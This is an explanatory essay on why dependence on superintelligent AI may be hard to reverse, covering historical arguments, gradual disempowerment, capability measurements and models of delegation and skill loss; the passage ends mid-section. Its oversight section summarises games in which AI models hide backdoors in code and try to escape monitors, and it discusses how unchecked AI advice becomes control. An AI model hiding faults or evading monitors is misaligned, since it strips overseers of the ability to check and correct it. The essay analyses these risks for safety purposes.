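# Why dependence on superintelligent AI may be harder to reverse than dependence on human experts

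## What it means to reverse a dependence

Superintelligent AI, which nobody has built yet, would outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Much of the writing about its dangers is about systems that turn on people, but an older line of thought is that people might come to need such a system so badly that they could no longer stop using it, whatever it did. The obvious reply is that people have always relied on others more able than themselves and have often managed to stop relying on them. For example, a ruler can dismiss his chief minister even if he understands very little of what the minister does.

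Kaiser Wilhelm II ended his government's dependence on Otto von Bismarck in 1890 by forcing him out. Bismarck had directed Prussian and then German policy for most of three decades. The new chancellor, General Leo von Caprivi, thought Bismarck's overlapping treaties were too complicated to maintain, and he let the secret one with Russia lapse. That decision may have badly hurt Germany later. But the state kept collecting taxes and running its army, and nobody needed Bismarck's permission.

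A Kaiser can dismiss a Bismarck, but people might be unable to get rid of an AI system. They would presumably keep the legal right to do so, and somebody would know how to cut its power. The difficulty is that people can have a right to withdraw without being able to use it.

### Dependence, reversal and authority

Dependence means relying on someone or something for work that one cannot soon replace and whose loss would do serious harm. A café that buys its bread from one baker does not depend on him if three others deliver to the same street, because it could quickly switch. A chess player who could never match her computer's analysis does not depend on it either, because she would lose only some games if it broke.

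A dependence is reversed when people can again do the work themselves, or do without it, and the resulting harm is bearable. That harm includes both what goes wrong during the change and what stays worse afterwards. Wilhelm's Germany suffered lasting harm, since it was left with a simpler foreign policy and a less friendly Russia. People will disagree about how much harm is bearable, and they will set different limits for a treaty and a water supply.

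Wilhelm replaced one chancellor with another and never tried to govern without one. Replacing one AI system with another is much the same. It may fix whatever was wrong with the old system, but it leaves people as dependent on AI as they were before.

Authority can be formal or de facto. Formal authority is the right to decide under the law or a contract. De facto authority is the power to decide in practice, and someone without the formal right can hold it. A British monarch may legally refuse assent to any bill that Parliament passes, but none has done so since 1708. A right to withdraw from an AI system could likewise remain formally valid even when the losses from using it would be far too great to accept.

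### How advice turns into decision

De facto authority can change hands without anyone seizing it. Suppose a ruler asks his treasurer how high to set a tax. At first, the ruler works through the figures himself and sometimes overrules the advice. But the treasurer is usually right and checking is tedious, so the ruler checks less. After some years, the finances have grown more complicated, mostly in ways the treasurer designed, and the ruler has lost the habit of reading accounts, so he can no longer tell good advice from bad.

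He can still refuse, but he has no alternative to propose, and the army and the creditors have planned on the treasurer's scheme going ahead. He can see the harm that refusing would do, but not whether accepting would do any. So he accepts every time, and the treasurer is in effect making the decisions, though he still calls them advice.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled part of this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a superior has the right to choose among several projects, but a subordinate may know more about them. Some of the projects would be disastrous, so an uninformed superior will not pick at random. If his interests and the subordinate's overlap enough, he approves whatever the subordinate recommends. Whoever has the information therefore has the real authority, and the superior can regain it only by informing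 himself.

In that model the superior can always turn everything down and be no worse off. Dependence takes this option away, as a small addition to the model shows. Suppose he expects a proposal to be worth *v* to him, compared with leaving things as they are, and loses *L* if he refuses and the adviser's work stops. He accepts whenever *v* is greater than −*L*. If *L* is close to zero, he accepts only proposals that he expects to benefit him. If *L* is 10, he will accept a proposal that he expects to leave him 9 worse off. If he cannot check the advice, he also relies on the adviser for his estimate of *v*.

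The ruler can lose his authority even if the treasurer is honest and wise and the country is well run. But a human adviser's hold is never complete, because the ruler can still threaten his salary, his house and his life.

### Four conditions of reversal

What would the ruler need in order to get out? The following checklist is this reference's own.

1. A standard people can reach: the work, or some simpler version that will do, lies within human ability.
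2. A source to learn from: practitioners, records, the finished work or the departing expert can still teach it.
3. Something to carry the work meanwhile: a substitute, a reserve or a cruder method keeps serious harm away while people learn.
4. The authority and will to withdraw: those who want to leave can give the order and make it stick, and they can bear the cost long enough to finish.

Suppose a firm that bottles spring water has one engineer, who built the bottling line's control system over fifteen years and has written down perhaps half of what she knows. The owner wants to replace her. Other engineers do this kind of work, so a newcomer can reach her standard, or can install a cruder off-the-shelf controller that wastes a little more water. The newcomer can learn from her files, from the machine itself, and from her, if the owner treats her well during her notice period. Much of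 her skill is tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice and contact and never fully write down, so the newcomer may learn more from her last three months at the firm than from her files. In the meantime, a contractor can keep the line going, or the firm can sell from stock. The owner has the right to dismiss her and can get through two poor quarters.

Removing any one of these conditions would make the engineer harder to replace. If no other engineer could ever understand the controller, a full warehouse would only postpone the stoppage. If she left overnight with her notebooks, even an able successor would have to work out the system from its behaviour. With no stock, no contractor and a hospital waiting for deliveries, the firm might fail before the successor had learned anything. And if the bank had made her employment a term of its loan, the owner could be unable to replace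 her even with everything else in place. The conditions trade off to some extent, since a larger stock allows more time for learning. They can also decay for years without anyone noticing, because nobody tests them until somebody tries to end the dependence.

### What would be different about AI

Those who expect dependence on AI to be harder to reverse than dependence on any human expert point to three differences. One is that the gap in ability may keep growing. Other people can learn the bottling engineer's skills, but each new AI system might raise the standard while people are still trying to catch up.

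Dependence on AI may also be harder to reverse because there may be no human experts left to turn to. A firm that loses an engineer can hire a successor because other firms and universities employ and train engineers for their own reasons. If AI does the work everywhere, they no longer have those reasons, and everybody becomes dependent at the same time.

Lost human skills may also not come back. People lose skills they stop using, and newcomers never acquire skills they don't have to practise. Once the last practitioners have died, learners would have to start from records or from an AI system's lessons, which they couldn't check independently.

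The counterargument relies on a kind of control that people have over AI but never had over human experts. Engineers can copy an AI system, inspect it, retrain it and go back to an earlier version, and no ruler could do any of that with a minister. But a restored system is still an AI system, and it may still be doing work that people cannot do.

### The history of the claim

Samuel Butler made this claim in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper that he signed "Cellarius". The letter applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler wrote that machines were improving much faster than animals or plants, and that people were breeding their own successors. He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, well fed and kindly treated. He called for the destruction of every machine, and argued that if this was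 impossible, the impossibility itself proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

The letter is a satire, and its last step, from dependence to control, does not follow. People could not give up farming either, yet hardly anyone thinks that wheat controls them. Dependence gives a thing authority only if it also determines what its users do, as an adviser can, and Butler omitted this condition. He did see that the dependence was mutual. Machines could not feed, repair or reproduce themselves, so for the time being they depended entirely on people.

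Butler reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator finds a country that has abolished machinery and translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do it. The treatise warns that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". It also claims that if people lost every tool at once, along with the knowledge of how to make more, the species would be extinct in six weeks. The Erewhonians therefore compromised, haggling until they settled on a cutoff of 271 years. They kept whatever had been in use for longer than that and destroyed the rest. Though comic, the novel seriously amends the letter by suggesting that giving up all machinery would be fatal, but that a society can return to an earlier level of machinery if it still knows how to live at that level.

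E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes a society that no longer knows how to repair the system it depends on. People live underground in single cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. The Machine eventually fails, from wear rather than malice. The engineers who understood the whole system have died. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, and the better they know their own duties, the less they understand each other's. The authorities have abolished the respirators people need to visit the surface, because cultivated people see no point in going. When the music develops a fault, listeners complain to a committee, which forwards the complaint, and they gradually come to hear the fault as part of the tune. When the beds later fail to appear, the committee admits that the repair apparatus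 itself needs repair, and the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to study how the central power station in France works.

Forster added to Butler's argument the idea that the ability to leave can decay. In Butler's letter, people cannot leave because they need the machines. In Forster's story, they have also thrown away the equipment for leaving, at a time when losing it did them no harm, and have lowered their expectations so steadily that they no longer want to complain. In theory, the Machine is still a human tool. A few people do survive on the surface, and the hero dies believing that they will carry on. The story is not evidence, but it describes in detail how people can lose the ability to leave.

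In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), written when programs had begun to learn checkers, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a learning machine may quickly develop strategies that baffle its programmers. Because people are slow, their criticism of a machine may come after the damage is done. The examples picked out in a later LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, include a machine trained on a war game. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. Another example is the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water, cannot stop it, and nearly drowns before his master comes home.

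Norbert Wiener argued that no servant can be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. His example was a clever Greek slave with a less intelligent Roman owner. The slave must often have controlled his owner's actions while supposedly obeying him, even though the owner had absolute legal power over him. Wiener's argument explains why advice that nobody can check, or check in time, effectively becomes a decision. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener also used, the master knew the words to stop the broom, but people who depend on a superintelligent AI may have no one who can step in like that.

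Bill Joy's 2000 *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* brought the argument to a wide audience. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, quoted a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with homemade bombs. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and read it with some sympathy before learning who wrote it. Kaczynski granted that people would never deliberately hand over power to machines, and that machines need not seize it. People would accept more and more of the machines' decisions simply because those decisions gave better results. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for humans to make, and by then people could not switch the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy condemned Kaczynski but said the argument still needed an answer.

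The passage combines ideas that earlier writers had treated separately. People take each step toward dependence voluntarily and for sensible reasons, but reversing it becomes more harmful along the way, until it would do more harm than staying dependent plausibly could. The passage assumes, without explaining why, that nobody keeps up the older ways of doing things while the machines take over. Joy's own remedy was to stop earlier, by giving up research into the most dangerous technologies.

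In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that civilisation has so far continued only because each generation has taught the next. He put the total effort at roughly a trillion person-years of learning and teaching, spread over the about hundred billion people who have ever lived. People kept this up because hospitals and power grids needed trained people to run them, and books alone were not enough. Once machines can run them, people lose the practical reason to learn how, and a chain of teaching that took thousands of years to build could break within a few generations. Russell thought the remedy would have to be cultural, because no feature of the machines could make people want to stay competent.

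*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives the most systematic version of the argument so far. It examines what happens if AI, instead of suddenly taking over, becomes a little more capable each year and people keep using it wherever it does better than they do. The paper makes six claims, summarized below.

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve human preferences fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
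2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and the fact that these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both of these influences weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
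6. If they drift away from human interests together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Much of the argument depends on the idea that being needed gives people leverage. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes, and whose soldiers might refuse an order, has reasons to listen to them besides elections. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income and have less reason to listen. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies, with automated police and armed forces, would need its citizens even less, and would have less reason to invest in their skills. Butler's machines had to keep people alive because they needed people to feed and mend them. If the treasurer in the earlier example no longer needed the ruler for anything, the ruler would lose his last hold on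 him.

This is also why Kulveit and colleagues think the loss would be "effectively irreversible". People would have to undo it with votes, strikes, purchases and protests, which would already have stopped working. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. For example, if the state shares out the wealth that AI creates, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. A country that held back alone would fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on the use of AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more companies and governments stand to lose from the limits, the harder they will try to get round them. In the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, although they believe that people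 can still intervene.

All of these arguments rest on incentives and historical analogy. Kulveit and colleagues do not measure irreversibility, and they acknowledge how much remains unmeasured. They propose indicators that researchers might track, such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the complexity of legislation. They list the location of any tipping point as an open research question. They also give no measure to support their claim that present institutions serve people "fairly well". This matters because a society that already corrects its mistakes badly would have less to lose and would be less likely to notice the loss.

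*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which examines this scenario and a related one, finds that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled, it would help with the widening gap, because people would have a fixed standard to aim at and more time to reach it. It would help citizens much less if their government had already stopped needing them, since existing systems could keep doing the work.

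Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the path to permanent disempowerment into three steps: people transfer important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence, and then lose every realistic means of regaining it. They insist that each step needs its own evidence and that delegation alone does not establish the outcome, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. That list overlaps with the checklist above but omits a source from which people could relearn the work. Kulveit and colleagues make their strongest case for the first two steps, explaining why people would hand over decisions and how their influence would then shrink. For the final step, they give good reasons for concern but no example of its having happened.

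## How large the gap between people and AI can grow

How hard it is to do without an expert depends largely on the capability gap, the difference between what she can do and what the people relying on her can do alone. The gap between people is limited because an expert has the same kind of brain as everyone else and perhaps forty or fifty working years to train it. She started out knowing nothing about her trade and learned it, so other people can usually learn it too, even if they take longer or never become quite as good.

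Chess shows how small the gaps at the top can be. Chess organisations give each player an Elo rating, which rises when she scores better than her rating predicted and falls when she scores worse. If her rating is A and her opponent's is B, and a draw counts as half a point, her expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A chess player rated 400 points below her opponent can expect to score one point for every ten the opponent scores. ChessTV's *Top 10 Chess Players in the World (April 2026)* (2026) ranks Magnus Carlsen first at 2840 and Gukesh D tenth at 2748, so Gukesh could expect about 37 points from a hundred games against Carlsen. A month later, Yagiz Kaan Erdogmus passed 2700 at the age of fourteen, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). A player rated 2700 could expect about 31 points from the same number of games against Carlsen.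 If Carlsen retired, organisers would easily find people who play nearly as well, and children would keep learning to play at that level.

A bounded gap can still be wide. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan died in 1920 and left notebooks full of results, mostly without proofs. Other mathematicians eventually worked through them, though they were still doing so in the 1990s.

AI systems have no obvious limit comparable to those on human experts. Developers can give a system more computing power or a better design, and it does not retire. People who call the gap between humans and AI "unbounded" mean that it can grow past any fixed size, but they may be asking any of three questions: how far the scores diverge, whether people can still check the work, and whether people can still learn to do it. These questions can have different answers. For example, a computer can find the two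 prime factors of a number far too long for anyone to factor by hand, yet anyone who knows long multiplication can check the answer by multiplying the factors.

### What leaving costs

Exit cost is what people lose when they stop relying on an expert or an AI system. The numbers in the following example are made up for illustration.

A town's waterworks employs a foreign engineer whose work is worth 10 a year. She leaves, and a local trainee takes over. His work is worth 4 in his first year (year 0 in the table), and its value rises by 1 a year until it matches hers. The town's losses shrink each year and total 21 by the time he catches up.

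Suppose the town had relied on an AI system instead. The system's work is worth 20 in year 0 and would have been worth 20 percent more each year. The same trainee takes over and learns at the same speed, but the value of his work stops rising at 10, the most any person's work can be worth.

| Year | Trainee | Engineer | Loss without engineer | AI system | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
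| 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 24.0 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 28.8 | 22.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 34.6 | 27.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 41.5 | 33.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 49.8 | 40.8 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 59.7 | 49.7 |

By year 6, when the trainee has fully replaced the engineer, the town without its AI system is losing about 50 a year. It has lost about 209 in all, and the annual loss keeps growing.

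Growth makes the loss large, but the loss would be permanent even without it. An AI system that stayed at 20 forever would still leave the town 10 short every year, because people stop at 10. Growth matters more if the town cares less about distant losses than near ones. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a steady loss of 10 a year adds up to about 200 in today's terms, but a loss that grows by 20 percent a year has no finite total at any discount rate below 20 percent.

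The table compares leaving with staying, so its losses include improvements that the town never had. In year 6 the trainee does the job as well as the engineer ever did. Whether the town suffers harm or only misses a benefit depends on how much it needs.

### How far scores diverge

Chess programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s and kept improving. CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that plays chess programs against each other, rated the program Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its May 2026 list for fast games. Carlsen's rating that month was still 2840. For a gap of 952 points, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of about 0.004 per game, equivalent to one draw and no wins in roughly 120 games.

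That figure is only a rough guide, because the two ratings come from different pools. The international chess federation rates people who play people, while CCRL rates programs that play programs. The two pools don't play each other regularly, so a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other. Even one program's rating can vary widely between variants of chess. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, listed Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one variant with shuffled starting positions and at 3829 in another. Based on his rating, Carlsen would be expected to draw about one game in 680 against a program rated 4093 and about one in 150 against a program rated 3829.

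Because a chess player's score cannot fall below zero, improvements in an engine eventually make almost no difference to the results, however high its rating rises. Carlsen reached that point against Stockfish long ago. Another 400 points for Stockfish would cut his expected draws from one in 120 games to one in 1,200, and he would hardly notice. Work with no natural upper limit on its value, such as discovering new drugs, is more like the waterworks, where each improvement in the AI system adds to what people would lose if they stopped using it.

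METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains the best-known measurements outside games. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It uses these times to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. When METR (2026) re-estimated fourteen models on a larger set of tasks, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

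A 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do whatever a person does in 16 hours. METR uses tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the professionals who attempt them lack the background that someone in the job would have. AI systems do worse on messier tasks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and results are uneven even among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

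The scale also can't measure tasks beyond human ability, because METR defines a task's length by how long a person needs to do it. Time horizons are good evidence that AI systems can do longer and longer human tasks, but they help little in judging how far a system might exceed human ability.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The index ranks models against one another, so this 41-point rise measures progress since GPT-4 but not how far any model is above or below people.

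### Whether people can still check the work

If the townspeople could reliably check an AI system's work, they would keep some authority over it even if none of them could do the work themselves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well checking holds up as the gap widens. They had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini":

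- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out from conversation which other player is secretly killing them off.
- In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument between two debaters and decides who is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program in which the Houdini may have hidden a fault.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company, while another model narrates and decides the outcome.

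For each role, the researchers fitted a line showing how skill at the game rises with general ability. They took general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. A gap of 400 points means visitors would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven. From the fitted lines, the researchers estimated that oversight across such a gap would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. The estimated rates were lower for wider gaps. The Debate rate is only slightly above the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin.

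These estimates already assume the most favourable arrangement for the Guards. In this arrangement, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and so on up to the strongest, and every step has to succeed. People who relied on this chain would depend on every model in it, because they could not check the strongest one themselves.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the Guards gained more from extra ability than the Houdinis did. In Backdoor Code the Houdinis gained more, but only because more capable models more often produced a fault that worked. They were no better at hiding it. These results are more encouraging for AI overseers, which developers can also make more capable, than for human overseers, whose ability stays roughly the same.

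The percentages are extrapolations from fairly simple games, and none of the Guards was a person. The Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers had told them to. An AI system that was not trying to deceive anyone would be easier to check, although the people relying on it might not know whether it was trying to deceive them. Real AI outputs, such as long programs and mathematical proofs, raise other difficulties.

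Engels and colleagues also point out that oversight has to keep succeeding. If each round carries the same independent chance of a failure that permanently ends human control, their formula gives the probability that people are still in control. It falls to half after 69 rounds when the chance is 1 percent per round, and within seven rounds when it is 10 percent. People who can end their dependence can limit the number of rounds.

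### Whether people can still learn it

Professional Go players got better after AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply.

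Several results suggest that the players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60 percent of the moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would not have helped.

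Professional Go players also became better at trying new moves. Before the programs arrived, a move that made the game differ from every earlier recorded game lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards the difference was less than 0.1 points. Shin and colleagues could not run an experiment comparing professionals who studied with programs to those who didn't, so something else may have contributed. Still, players had barely improved in the 66 years before the programs arrived, so the timing is hard to attribute to coincidence.

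DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that its network contains many of the concepts human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that were new to people and tried to teach them to human players. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and searched its internal activity for patterns that separated the two. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because those patterns fitted human games too well.

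The study tested four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives ratings between 2700 and 2800 for three of them. Each player tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, which nobody named or explained. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. One player went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12. Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

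Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The study had only four players and no comparison group, and the lesson may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. They still missed more than half of the new puzzles, even though the researchers had chosen concepts that looked teachable. So people can learn some of what a superhuman system has discovered, but how much more they could learn is unknown.

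Chess and Go are also unusually good settings for learning. The rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a player can test an idea the same day. Someone who runs a water supply or an economy may wait years to find out that a decision was wrong. The players in both studies were also already experts, and rebuilding a skill that people had lost would be much harder for an AI teacher than teaching experts.

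### Ceilings, and how much is enough

On some tasks, more intelligence stops helping beyond a certain point. Engels and colleagues tested models on a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 can always win, because her opponent can only reach a number from 17 to 20. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1, so the first player can guarantee a win by starting with 1. The more capable models found this strategy, and further ability didn't help them, since even a child who memorises those numbers can play as well as a superintelligent AI.

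A ceiling on performance helps only if people can reach it. The ceiling in chess is perfect play, and the strongest programs may be close to it. The top eight programs on one of Banks's rating lists are within 33 points of each other, which could be a sign that they are near the ceiling, though they may have similar ratings because programmers borrow each other's methods. Whether or not the programs are near the ceiling, the best human would still be about a thousand points below them.

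The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that intelligence alone would produce such gaps in the wider world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people have always gained it by using tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement, they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, in how people use them. They do not necessarily rule out superintelligent AI, as *Existential and/or Normal Technology* points out, but they reject scenarios in which it arrives within a few years.

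Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuasion. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argued that these predictions were false or soon would be. The prediction about persuasion now looks wrong. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

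Even if people working with AI can always keep up with it, they lose its help when they stop using it. The difficulty of reversal therefore depends on the gap between people with AI and people without it, which may be just as wide as the gap between people and AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive about deployment, because people do not depend on AI for work they have never handed over, however capable it becomes.

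A better objection is that people only need to perform adequately to reverse their dependence, and adequate performance may be far below what the AI system achieves. Suppose the town with the waterworks needs work worth 8 a year. The trainee falls short by 4, 3, 2 and 1 in successive years, and reaches 8 in year 4. The total shortfall is 10, whether he replaced an engineer whose work was worth 10 a year or an AI system whose work was worth 60. If needs stay fixed, a growing gap doesn't make it more harmful to stop using the AI system. Carlsen can be rated a thousand points below Stockfish and still make a living from chess, because tournaments do not let his opponents use it.

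But needs may change. In correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move, the main international federation allows programs. A grandmaster who refused to use one would struggle against amateurs who did. She would play as well as before, but that would no longer be enough, because how well she needs to play depends on what her opponents use. Companies and armies are in much the same position. A ban could protect them as it protects Carlsen, but only if their rivals obeyed it.

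The standard can also rise without any rivals. Suppose the AI system runs the waterworks so well that the town doubles in size, lets its reserve wells silt up, and builds houses where the old settling tanks stood. The town now needs work worth 16 a year. Training alone cannot close the gap once needs exceed what people can reach, a threshold that researchers try to locate with formal models of delegation. The trainee still gets to 10, as good as the engineer who once served the town well, and the town is 6 short every year. It could dig out the wells and knock down the houses, or some of its people could move away, but that would be much harder on the town than a few bad years while somebody learns the job.

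## Mathematical models of delegation and skill loss

The trainee at the waterworks practised every day because the AI system was gone. If he could still hand it any task that it did better, he would practise less, learn more slowly, and have more reason to hand over the next task. Several papers from 2026 model this loop with equations to study when it causes people to lose their skills and what would restore those skills.

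The models rely on two ideas, bistability and hysteresis. Bistability means that a system has two stable outcomes, and its starting point determines which one it reaches. A sailing dinghy, for example, is stable both upright and upside down. It recovers from a small push but capsizes after a large one. Hysteresis means that a change persists after its cause has gone. A dinghy capsized by a gust stays upside down after the wind drops, until somebody rights it.

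In the models, the upright dinghy corresponds to skilled people who delegate little, and the capsized one to people who delegate everything and have lost their skills. In the equations below, *s* is a person's unaided skill, from 0 to 1, and *p* is the share of their tasks that they delegate to AI; d*s*/d*t* and d*p*/d*t* are the rates at which these change.

### A learner who follows the results

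Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, modelled one learner who faces a long series of similar tasks. She learns from the tasks she does herself, forgets when she delegates, and keeps comparing her own results with the AI's. If the AI does better, she delegates more. The two equations are

d*s*/d*t* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ps*]

d*p*/d*t* = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

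Here *a* is the AI's skill on the same scale as hers, Δ sets how strongly her skill decays without use, and κ sets how quickly she changes her habits. In the skill equation, (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) is what she gains from practice, and Δ*ps* is what she forgets. In the delegation equation, the bracket compares her errors with the AI's, and delegation grows when hers are larger.

Suppose a school rule fixed the share of tasks she delegates at *p*. Her skill would then settle at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*), whatever level above zero it started from. If Δ is 2 and she delegates a third of her tasks, her skill settles at one half. She would end up less skilled than if she delegated nothing, but her skill could not get stuck below that level.

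When she chooses for herself, the model has two stable outcomes. In one she has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other she has no skill and delegates everything. Between them lies a saddle point, which works like a mountain pass. A ball placed exactly on the pass stays there, but a nudge to either side sends it down into one valley or the other. At the saddle, neither skill nor delegation is changing. The delegation equation then requires *s* = *a*, and the skill equation gives

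*p* = (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + Δ*a*).

The saddle lies at a delegation of one third when AI skill is 0.5 and Δ is 2, and at about 0.05 when AI skill is 0.9.

The saddle is one point on the boundary between the two outcomes and applies only to a learner whose skill equals the AI's, so these figures are not safe limits. The boundary rises with skill, so a beginner can safely delegate less and an expert more. The outcomes in this table come from solving the equations numerically with the paper's default values, which are 0.5 for the AI's skill, 2 for Δ and 3 for κ.

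| Skill at the start | Delegation at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | Full skill, no delegation |
| 0.4 | 30% | No skill, full delegation |
| 0.9 | 60% | Full skill, no delegation |
| 0.9 | 80% | No skill, full delegation |

An expert who starts by delegating 60 percent of her work at first sees her skill drop to about 0.7, but she cuts back before it falls below the AI's level because she still does better alone. An expert who starts at 80 percent falls below the AI's level before she changes her habits, and then delegates even more because the AI gets better results than she does.

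The percentages in the table are starting points, and delegation immediately moves away from them. A learner who followed a fixed rule of delegating exactly one third would retain half of full skill indefinitely, however good the AI became.

A more capable AI lowers the whole boundary. As *a* approaches 1, the boundary falls to zero, so even the slightest delegation eventually becomes total. People in the model can reach the best possible performance, which is set at 1. That assumption would not hold for a superintelligent AI, which the model can approximate only by setting *a* = 1.

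Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts below the AI's level may do better with its help for a while, but eventually performs worse than she would have without it. The proof relies on the unaided learner overtaking the AI at some point, which she always does if *a* is below 1. Nobody would overtake a superintelligent AI, so its users might never see the drop in their results that would otherwise warn them.

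Some remedies, such as a fee or a tedious form for every delegated task, would move the boundary back by making the learner treat the AI as if it were less capable. In the model, completely unskilled work carries a penalty of 1. Adding a penalty of 0.24 to each delegated task makes an AI with a skill of 0.9 only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.5, which moves the saddle from 0.05 back to one third.

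Studying the AI's answers helps too, as it helped the Go professionals. If the learner picked up skill from the AI's work as readily as she forgot her own, she would end up with half the AI's skill instead of none, though she would still delegate everything. Huang and Vishnoi call the model stylised and did not fit it to data from real learners.

### Copying colleagues

Most people decide whether to use AI partly by watching others. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, modelled a population whose members work either entirely alone or entirely with AI. Each member occasionally compares her results with a randomly chosen member's, and the better the other member is doing, the more likely she is to switch to that member's way of working.

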